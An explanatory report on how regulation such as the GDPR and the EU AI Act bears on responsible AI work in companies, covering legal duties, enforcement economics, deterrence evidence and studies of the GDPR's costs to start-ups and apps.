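# Regulation as a lever for responsible AI in industry: what legal mandates achieve and how they fail

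## Responsible AI in companies and the laws that now bear on it

Responsible AI is the work a company does to make its AI systems fair, safe, explainable and accountable; people also use the term for the resulting systems. For years companies could choose whether to do this work, but governments have begun to impose mandates, which are legal duties backed by penalties. The broadest are two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, and the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 and which takes effect in stages until August 2028. Some jurisdictions instead regulate a single use of AI. New York City, for example, requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. Lawmakers hope such mandates will change how companies build and use AI, but people disagree about whether they do that or mostly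 produce documents.

### The work inside a company

Amazon supplied the best-known example of what responsible AI work is meant to prevent. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had spent several years on experimental software that scored job applicants from one to five stars. Engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and it came to favour similar CVs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's" (as in "captain of a women's chess club") and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers neutralised those terms but could not rule out that the software would use other proxies for sex, and Amazon abandoned the project. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

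Fairness testing is the part of the work that would catch such a fault early. A system is fair, loosely, when it does not put people at a disadvantage for belonging to a group, such as women or an ethnic minority. To test for that, someone has to choose a measure, and the measures can disagree. "Disparate impact" compares the share of each group that the system selects. "Equal opportunity" compares those shares among qualified people only. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, and the tool picks exactly those 60. It treats qualified men and women alike, so it passes on equal opportunity, yet it selects men at twice the rate of women. (The test also takes the label "qualified" on trust, and past hiring decisions may have skewed that too.)

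Explanation means finding out why a system produced a given output and giving an answer that an engineer, a recruiter or a rejected applicant can use. Software toolkits help by estimating how much each input contributed to a score, which can reveal that the word "women's" is lowering applicants' scores. Documentation records where the data came from, what the developers assumed and how the system performed in tests. In Amazon's case, it would have included the fact that men had sent most of the CVs. Before release, a committee or a named manager reviews all this and can hold the product back.

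The last two also serve accountability. A company is accountable for an AI system when an identifiable person or unit has to explain how a decision came about, put right what went wrong, and face consequences for failing to do either.

The fullest account of who does responsible AI work in companies is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the older studies, the work fell to individual enthusiasts or to model developers reacting to a public incident, and some developers found bias in their systems by accident. From about 2023, researchers began to meet people with dedicated posts, such as responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. User-experience designers and programme managers often help people from different disciplines work together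 on tasks such as making a model's workings transparent. Some companies now have cross-functional oversight boards, and at some of them good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own work, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

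### What prompts a company to do it

Responsible AI work takes time and staff, and it can delay a launch. Deng and colleagues found reports in more than 120 of the 161 studies that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. People who want companies to do more of it therefore look for a pressure that managers already feel.

Companies face pressure from customers to make their AI more responsible. In two of the studies, work on explainability gained support inside the company once buyers visibly asked for more transparent systems. Companies also worry about their reputation, but this can lead them to focus on damage control. One group of practitioners described instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for harmful bias. Employees also press for change, though those who do often report burnout and resistance from leadership. Companies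 face legal liability too, because ordinary discrimination law applies to a hiring decision whether or not software had a part in it, so a rejected applicant may have a claim.

Regulation is the remaining source of pressure on companies. Practitioners told researchers that they cite both existing and upcoming laws to win budget for responsible AI work. Deng and colleagues found evidence that this works best in companies that already have a legal and compliance department.

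### The GDPR

The GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, rather than AI specifically. It applies to AI because companies train systems on such data and process more of it when they use those systems. Its rules on the legal basis for processing data, impact assessments and automated decisions matter most for AI.

An organisation needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. AI developers mostly rely on two of them, consent and "legitimate interests". The second permits processing that serves a real interest of the organisation, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. Developers often use it for training because they cannot get consent from everyone whose data is in a very large training set. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that lawyers have disputed whether it covers this use.

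Article 9 adds a stricter rule that prohibits processing special categories of data, such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. This complicates fairness testing, because a company needs data on ethnicity to find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. Sex and age are not special categories, so tests for those are easier to run.

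Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The Article lists systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions as an example, so software that ranks job applicants will normally qualify. The organisation has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. If the risk remains high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. It does not have to publish the assessment.

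Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the outcome. A company can avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter review an applicant's score before sending a rejection letter, provided the recruiter has real influence over the result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

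Article 83 sets fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the organisational duties, including impact assessments. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, the legal-basis rules or people's rights under Article 22.

These rules may change but have not yet done so. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would narrow the definition of personal data, state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, subject to conditions, and streamline impact assessments. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports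 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, while Cornelißen finds that their text still includes the clause on legitimate interests. The three institutions can negotiate only after Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. In mid-November the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

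### The AI Act: risk levels and roles

The AI Act resembles product-safety law more than data protection law. A company's obligations depend on what its system is used for, and the European Commission's *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk.

The top level consists of practices that the Act bans. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems form the second level and bear the strictest duties short of a ban. The third level carries only transparency duties. For instance, chatbot providers must ensure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial in machine-readable form. Most AI falls outside these levels and carries no specific duties, only a general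 one on staff training.

An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as certain medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields including employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The list includes CV-sorting software and credit scoring. A provider can avoid the Annex III classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must still document that assessment and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which probably include tools that rank applicants by their personal traits.

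The duties fall mainly on two parties, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. A software company that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and the supermarket chain that screens cashiers with it is a deployer. The Act also binds providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU. Under Article 25, the supermarket chain becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or turns a general-purpose chatbot into a system for ranking applicants.

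### Duties on high-risk systems

The table gives the provider's main duties in the wording now in force, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked.

| Duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse; reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable"; test against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand; repeat throughout the system's life |
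| Data governance (Art. 10) | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; examine them for bias that could lead to discrimination, and act on what turns up |
| Technical documentation (Arts. 11, 18) | Write it before release, in enough detail for an authority to judge compliance, and keep it for ten years |
| Logging (Arts. 12, 19) | Build the system so that it records events automatically; keep logs under the provider's control for at least six months |
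| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Tell deployers the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Design the system so that the people in charge of it can understand it, override it and stop it, and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and declare the accuracy figures |
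| Quality management (Art. 17) | Maintain written procedures for all of the above, including who in management answers for what |

Before release, the provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and no outside body checks it. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. After release, it must monitor the system's performance, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw the system if it turns out not to comply.

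Words like "appropriate", "acceptable" and "sufficiently representative" are vague. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards written by European standards bodies, are supposed to specify what these words require. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. It may comply another way, but then has to show that its method works.

Deployers have fewer obligations, mostly in Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend it and tell both the provider and the authority. Employers must inform workers and their representatives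 before using such a system in the workplace, and deployers that use an Annex III system to make decisions about people must tell those people it is in use. Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, chiefly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses a hiring tool normally does not have to carry one out.

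### General-purpose models, supervision and fines

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 53, providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

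National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a maximum of €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 applies the lower figure instead. Article 101 sets a maximum of €15 million or 3%,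 whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models.

### The 2026 amendment and the timetable

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus moved faster than the part on data. Parliament voted on it on 16 June 2026, and it has been in force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 since 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Its largest effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, because the standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

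The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It softens the duty on staff training. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. The amendment also extends several concessions that the Act had reserved for small companies, such as simplified documentation, to firms with up to 749 employees, within certain financial limits.

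The new Article 4a matters most for fairness testing. It eases the conflict between such testing and Article 9 of the GDPR by allowing providers and deployers of any AI system to process special categories of data where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Companies may use these data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. They may not pass the data on and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. No one is required to run such tests on systems outside the high-risk category.

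The amended timetable, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* lays it out, has seven dates, four of which had passed by early December 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models; the rules on supervision; fines, except those for general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; fines for general-purpose model providers |
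| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-generated sexual images without consent and child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI under an authority's supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
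| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by existing safety law |

Until December 2027, an employer in the EU that uses software to rank applicants must comply with the GDPR, discrimination law and the AI Act's bans and general rules, but not with the Act's high-risk duties. Even then, according to Orrick, a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 will come under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The exception is a system meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

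## Why a legal duty might change what a company does

Lawmakers who impose duties like those in the AI Act rely on four claims about companies. The first is that companies spend too little on responsible AI without a legal duty. The second is that a law binding every competitor changes which choices are profitable. The third is that managers notice this change, and the fourth is that they respond by making their systems less harmful rather than by finding a way around the rule. The argument for mandates depends on all four claims, and there are reasons to doubt each of them.

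### Why companies underinvest

The people harmed by an AI system are often not the people who pay for it. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects has no contract with the vendor and may never learn that software played a part. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, whose biases are more likely to hurt the defendants than the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

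Buyers cannot easily correct this, because they struggle to judge the product. A supermarket chain can count the hours its hiring tool saves, but not the good cashiers the tool turned away. Buyers who cannot tell a carefully made product from a careless one will not pay more for it, so the vendor cannot recover the cost of the extra work. The vendor may not know how good its product is either. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks are hard to interpret, so developers can be overconfident about their own systems.

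Competition makes the problem worse because testing takes time, and a company that does it properly may reach the market after a rival that does not. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its safety work to move faster and the others cut theirs to keep up. Their relative positions barely change, but their products become riskier. This is a collective action problem because every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting.

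Suppose two vendors sell hiring software, and each decides whether to test it properly for bias. The table gives invented figures for one vendor's yearly profit, in millions of euros.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor tests | 10 | 7.5 |
| Vendor skips the tests | 11 | 9 |

The vendor earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip them and earn 9 million, although both would earn 10 million if they tested. Rivalry is only part of the problem, because a company with no competitors would still neglect harm to outsiders. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats rivalry and this neglect of outsiders as separate parts of the incentive to race.

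In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, loosened a voluntary commitment and gave the collective action problem as its reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company has an obvious interest in explaining a retreat this way, and the policy concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also favours having third parties govern all relevant frontier developers, including Anthropic itself.

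*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability.

Still, competition does not always make companies careless. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may bring no advantage in AI, since a latecomer can build on the leader's research and wait until regulation is clearer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which competition raises spending on safety. One provider supplies a language model to several companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, and the agencies negotiate a fee. Each agency then decides how much further training to pay for before competing for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot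 giving bad legal advice, cost an agency money, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it take business from rivals. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the gain from its work.

This result depends on accidents hurting the agencies through fines or lost reputation. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the model's main welfare measure does not directly count harm to consumers. The model gives good reason to doubt that rivalry alone makes companies careless, but it does not cover the rejected applicant, whose loss may have no consequences for anyone in the market.

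Rivals may also hold back because they share a danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose profits would end permanently in a disaster. This gives them a common interest in restraint, though they may still race. A biased hiring tool doesn't threaten its maker's whole industry in this way, so this kind of restraint probably does little for fairness.

### What changes when the law binds every rival

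A government can change the vendors' choice by penalising any vendor that skips the tests. If the penalty costs a vendor 2 million euros a year on average, skipping yields 9 million when the rival tests and 7 million when the rival also skips. Testing is then the better choice in both cases.

A smaller penalty leaves the outcome to trust. At 1.2 million, skipping yields 9.8 million if the rival tests and 7.8 million if it does not, so the vendor wants to do whatever its rival does. Let *q* be the chance, in the vendor's opinion, that the rival will test. Following the condition that Askell and colleagues set out for such games, testing pays when

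10*q* + 7.5(1 − *q*) > 9.8*q* + 7.8(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 60%. A law can therefore work partly by persuading each company that the others will obey it.

Rules on market entry reduce a company's need to trust its competitors. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) cites the EU's restriction on lead in electronics. Manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell their products in the EU, so they had little to lose if a competitor went on using lead. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety for a similar reason. Regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

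Companies could try to reach the same result by agreement, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI labs coordinate on safety research. Askell and colleagues compare two older self-regulation schemes in the United States. Nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects their plants, and chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions, which would suggest that voluntary cooperation works best when backed by law.

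However, a rule that binds every rival does not help if it is a bad rule. Askell and colleagues warn that poorly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology to judge how risky a system is, and without it they may be too strict or too lenient. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also cites critics who worry that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits.

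AI companies can relocate easily, so Askell and colleagues fear that national rules could lead countries to compete over regulation without making development more responsible. The EU's AI Act reduces this risk by applying outside the EU, so a vendor that moves abroad still has to comply if its tool ranks applicants in Spain. It can avoid the Act only by giving up EU customers, which some companies may do. In Tsoy's model, which assumes perfect enforcement, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, but very strict ones can drive the provider out of the market or stop other companies from adopting its AI model.

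### What a penalty is worth to the company

Economists usually measure deterrence by multiplying the size of a penalty by the chance of incurring it, an approach that owes much to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which amounts to an expected punishment of $100. A company that cares only about profit complies when

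*p* × *F* > *C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a sanction, *F* is its size and *C* is the yearly cost of complying.

A hypothetical company would pay 1 million euros a year to comply with a law and faces a 2% yearly chance of a 15 million euro fine if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 300,000 euros a year, so the company saves 700,000 euros a year on average by ignoring the law. The fine alone makes compliance worthwhile only when the yearly chance of a sanction passes 1/15, or about 6.7%. Fines that rise with turnover change the result for large companies. Under the AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros risks a fine of up to 300 million euros. At a 2% yearly chance, the maximum fine gives an expected penalty of 6 million euros a year.

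The formula also assumes that a company that complies will not be fined. If the rules are so vague that even a careful company has a 0.5% chance of receiving the 15 million euro fine, complying lowers its expected penalty by only 225,000 euros. Stigler similarly argues that convicting innocent people weakens everyone else's reason to obey.

A sanction can cost a company more than the fine. Suppose the authority also orders the company to take its system off the market, at a cost of 20 million euros in lost profit. The expected loss rises to 700,000 euros a year, which is still less than the cost of complying. But buyers can act without waiting for the authority. If customers who bring in 700,000 euros of profit a year refuse to buy a tool without a declaration of conformity, the company loses that money for certain. That loss and the expected fine together equal the cost of complying.

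A penalty can also damage a company's reputation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 sanctions that British authorities announced between 2001 and 2011. The authorities then published nothing until they had decided the penalty, so investors received all the news at once. The researchers measured the fall in each company's share value over three days, subtracted any fine and compensation, and counted the rest as reputational loss. On average, this loss was nearly nine times the fine. Where the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, the loss was 2.3% of the company's market value.

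If the invented company is worth 1 billion euros, a loss of 2.3% adds 23 million to the cost of a sanction, and compliance now pays. (Multiplying the fine by nine would add 135 million. That is probably too much, because the fines in the study were tiny compared with the companies' value, and larger payments did not bring larger reputational losses.)

| What the company loses if sanctioned | Total | Expected yearly loss at a 2% chance | Chance above which compliance pays |
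|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | €15m | €0.30m | 6.7% |
| Fine and market access | €35m | €0.70m | 2.9% |
| Fine, market access and reputation | €58m | €1.16m | 1.7% |

The last row may not apply to a hiring tool. Armour and colleagues found no significant reputational loss when misconduct harmed third parties, as in cases of lax controls on money laundering. Rejected applicants are third parties to the vendor, so its share price might not fall unless employers faced claims themselves and blamed the tool. Reputation would then help least with harm to outsiders, which is also the harm markets neglect most. In a VoxEU column, the same researchers concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties.

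### Whether managers notice

Few managers seem to know the numbers that the formula requires. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan chose eight serious environmental cases that US authorities had announced in 2000 and surveyed the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 businesses in the same industries. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry. Among those willing to guess the fine, 68% guessed too low by roughly a factor of ten. Yet 89% could remember a fine against some other company, and 63% said that hearing of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act, most often by reviewing their environmental programme.

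The managers who could describe particular cases were significantly more likely to have acted, but those who thought detection or a fine more likely were not. Thornton and colleagues concluded that most of the companies already complied for other reasons, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be caught and punished. A vendor needs the same reassurance when its choice depends on what its rival will do.

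Managers seem to weigh the odds and size of a penalty when they are given both. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, environmental managers presented with hypothetical choices were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and its likelihood, as the formula predicts. But when Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers about their actual work for *Motivating Management*, they found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any particular penalty. They also found that deterrence concerned small and medium-sized companies far more than large ones. All this evidence comes from a field where inspectors had been at work for decades. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so managers have no record of penalties under them to remember.

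### Law as a standard and as an argument

Managers may obey a law because they fear punishment, but they may also obey because they accept it as a statement of what is legitimate. Thornton and colleagues cite a study of house builders who ranked their duty to comply with building rules well above fear of fines. A sense of duty can motivate compliance even when the chance of a sanction is close to zero, but it depends on managers finding the rule reasonable and not feeling foolish for obeying it. Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, reckoned that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the authorities caught the 5%.

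Third, a legal duty can change arguments inside the company. Interviews in Deng and colleagues' review show that responsible AI staff already cite laws when they ask for money. If the law requires a bias test, an engineer who wants to run it no longer has to show that it is worth delaying the launch, and a product manager who wants to skip it has to explain why the company should break the law.

Anthropic (2026) describes a similar effect from a policy it wrote for itself. It says the policy served as "an internal forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for launching models, and that this led it to develop better filters for content about chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic could not rewrite a statute when it became inconvenient, as it did with this policy.

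These routes require different things from lawmakers. Larger fines and more inspections strengthen deterrence, but they will not make managers respect a rule that seems pointless. A legal argument helps only if someone in the company wants to make it and has enough influence to win.

### Reducing the harm or avoiding the rule

A manager who takes the law seriously may still look for the cheapest way to satisfy it. The expected penalty depends on what the authority detects, so a company can lower it either by reducing the harm or by making a breach harder to detect. In the earlier example, a company would lose 58 million euros if sanctioned. Doing nothing costs it 1.16 million a year on average, and real compliance costs 1 million. If it could instead spend 100,000 euros on documents that look right, and these cut the yearly chance of a sanction from 2% to 0.5%, its total expected cost would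 fall to 390,000 euros, making paperwork by far the cheapest option. Real compliance becomes cheaper only if the yearly chance of a sanction with paperwork alone is above about 1.6%. Larger penalties would lower that threshold, but the authority would still have to detect the breach behind the documents.

OpenAI's summary includes a hypothetical case. A company sells drone software with a failure rate that meets the regulator's criteria. The software also has a popular feature that explains its decisions, but the company knows the explanations are misleading and meant mainly to reassure. The regulator lacks the expertise to notice, and nobody finds out until a catastrophe.

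How lawmakers scale penalties can also steer companies towards the wrong work. Stigler observes that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for neglecting technical documentation as for failing to examine data for bias. Authorities can impose smaller fines for minor breaches, but if they fine both failures equally, a company has reason to fix whichever is cheaper, usually the documentation.

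Companies sometimes choose the more expensive response. In the survey by Thornton and colleagues, 32% of businesses said that penalties against other companies had led them to install new equipment, which can cost far more than reviewing a policy. But the businesses reported this themselves. Environmental inspectors can also sample the water leaving a plant, whereas an authority checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages older women needs data on the applicants, a measure of fairness and someone who can run the test.

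## Heavy-handed rules: when the burden outweighs the harm prevented

A rule is heavy-handed when its burden outweighs the harm it prevents. Such a rule can leave people worse off even when companies do exactly what lawmakers wanted. The burden includes what companies spend on staff, lawyers and audits, and what customers lose when a company delays a useful product, never builds it or keeps it out of Europe. The harm prevented is the harm people would have suffered without the rule, minus the harm they suffer with it. A rule prevents no harm if companies ignore it or were already doing what it requires.

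Critics call AI rules heavy-handed for several different reasons. The duties may be out of proportion to the harm a system could do, as when a vendor has to write a long technical file for a tool that could hardly hurt anyone. The scope may be too broad. A loose definition could require bias testing for software that books job interviews as well as for software that ranks applicants, where testing makes more sense. The rule may be too rigid or come too early, so that lawmakers write details into a statute before they know which harms will occur and then struggle to correct them. Or compliance may cost every company about the same amount, which burdens small companies most. Each complaint needs its own remedy, since shortening the list of high-risk uses, for example, does not help a small vendor whose product stays on it.

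A rule with a large compliance bill is too burdensome only if the bill exceeds the harm the rule prevents. Suppose a vendor pays 80,000 euros a year to comply with a law on hiring software. If compliance saves 200 qualified applicants from wrongful rejections that would have cost them 1,000 euros each, the rule prevents 200,000 euros of harm, more than it costs. If it saves only 20 applicants, the rule prevents 20,000 euros of harm, a quarter of what it costs.

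Even a worthwhile rule can be heavier than necessary. If a simple bias test for 30,000 euros would have protected 190 of the 200 people, the other 50,000 euros prevent a total of 10,000 euros in losses for the remaining ten.

### Why the same bill weighs more on a small firm

A bill of 80,000 euros is 8% of revenue for a company with 1 million euros in revenue and 0.008% for one with 1 billion. If both normally have a 10% profit margin, the small company loses 80% of its profit and the large one 0.08%.

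Not all compliance costs are fixed. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, 2024) note that the cost of a data protection officer may not depend on how much data a company holds, while the cost of answering people's requests about their data grows with the business. They cite survey estimates of GDPR compliance costs ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. Large companies therefore pay more in total, but probably less for each euro they earn.

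Fixed compliance costs also reduce competition. A start-up has to pay them before it has many customers, so some founders will not start a company, and established companies keep business they might have lost.

### Fewer deals and fewer apps after the GDPR

Economists have been measuring the burden of the GDPR since it took effect in 2018. Their main difficulty is working out what would have happened without it, so they usually use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in Europe with the change in a place where the law does not apply. For example, if European venture deals fell from 100 to 90 a month while American ones rose from 100 to 110, a researcher would estimate that the law reduced European deals by 20 a month rather than 10, assuming they would otherwise have grown as American deals did.

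Jia, Jin and Wagman used this design to study investment in technology ventures, and INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises the results. They used deals recorded in Crunchbase and VentureXpert from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, with a similar result relative to the rest of the world. The fall was about 31% for ventures that rely more on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old, and it was larger for ventures that sell to consumers than for those that sell to businesses. This pattern fits an effect of the GDPR better than a general European slump.

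The comparison becomes less reliable if money moves between the two places. If the GDPR led investors to shift ten deals from Berlin to Boston, Europe would have ten fewer deals and America ten more, so the estimated loss would be 20. The data also end less than a year after the law took effect. The fall was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so some investors may have been waiting to see how authorities would apply the law.

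*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, adds a third comparison, between industries more and less exposed to data rules, to control for anything that affected all European ventures alike. In the more exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer rounds. They seem to have become less willing to evaluate and back European data companies without a local partner.

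Neither study can show whether the missing investments would have been good for the public. If investors turned down businesses built on careless use of personal data, the law had its intended effect.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger effects on smartphone apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them mattered little compared with the drop in new apps. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so if they launch half as many, they also launch fewer that would have become popular. People used the apps launched after the GDPR 45.3% less, relative to the size of the market, than they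 had used earlier generations at the same age. From this the researchers estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

That estimate assumes developers cannot predict success at all. When the researchers allowed them a little foresight, which fitted some of the data better, the loss fell to 17.5%.

The study also has no comparison group of apps that the law did not affect. The GDPR covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure was between 37.7% and 50%. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but another cause could have produced the same numbers.

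Computer scientists Kollnig and Binns argue that Google itself may have removed the apps that disappeared. In *Response* (2022), they objected that the study lacked a control condition and probably overestimated the exits. In their full critique, on a University of Oxford website (2022), they explain that Google began its first large purge of outdated apps at about the same time and was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and the number of apps in its store stayed constant in the quarter when the GDPR took effect.

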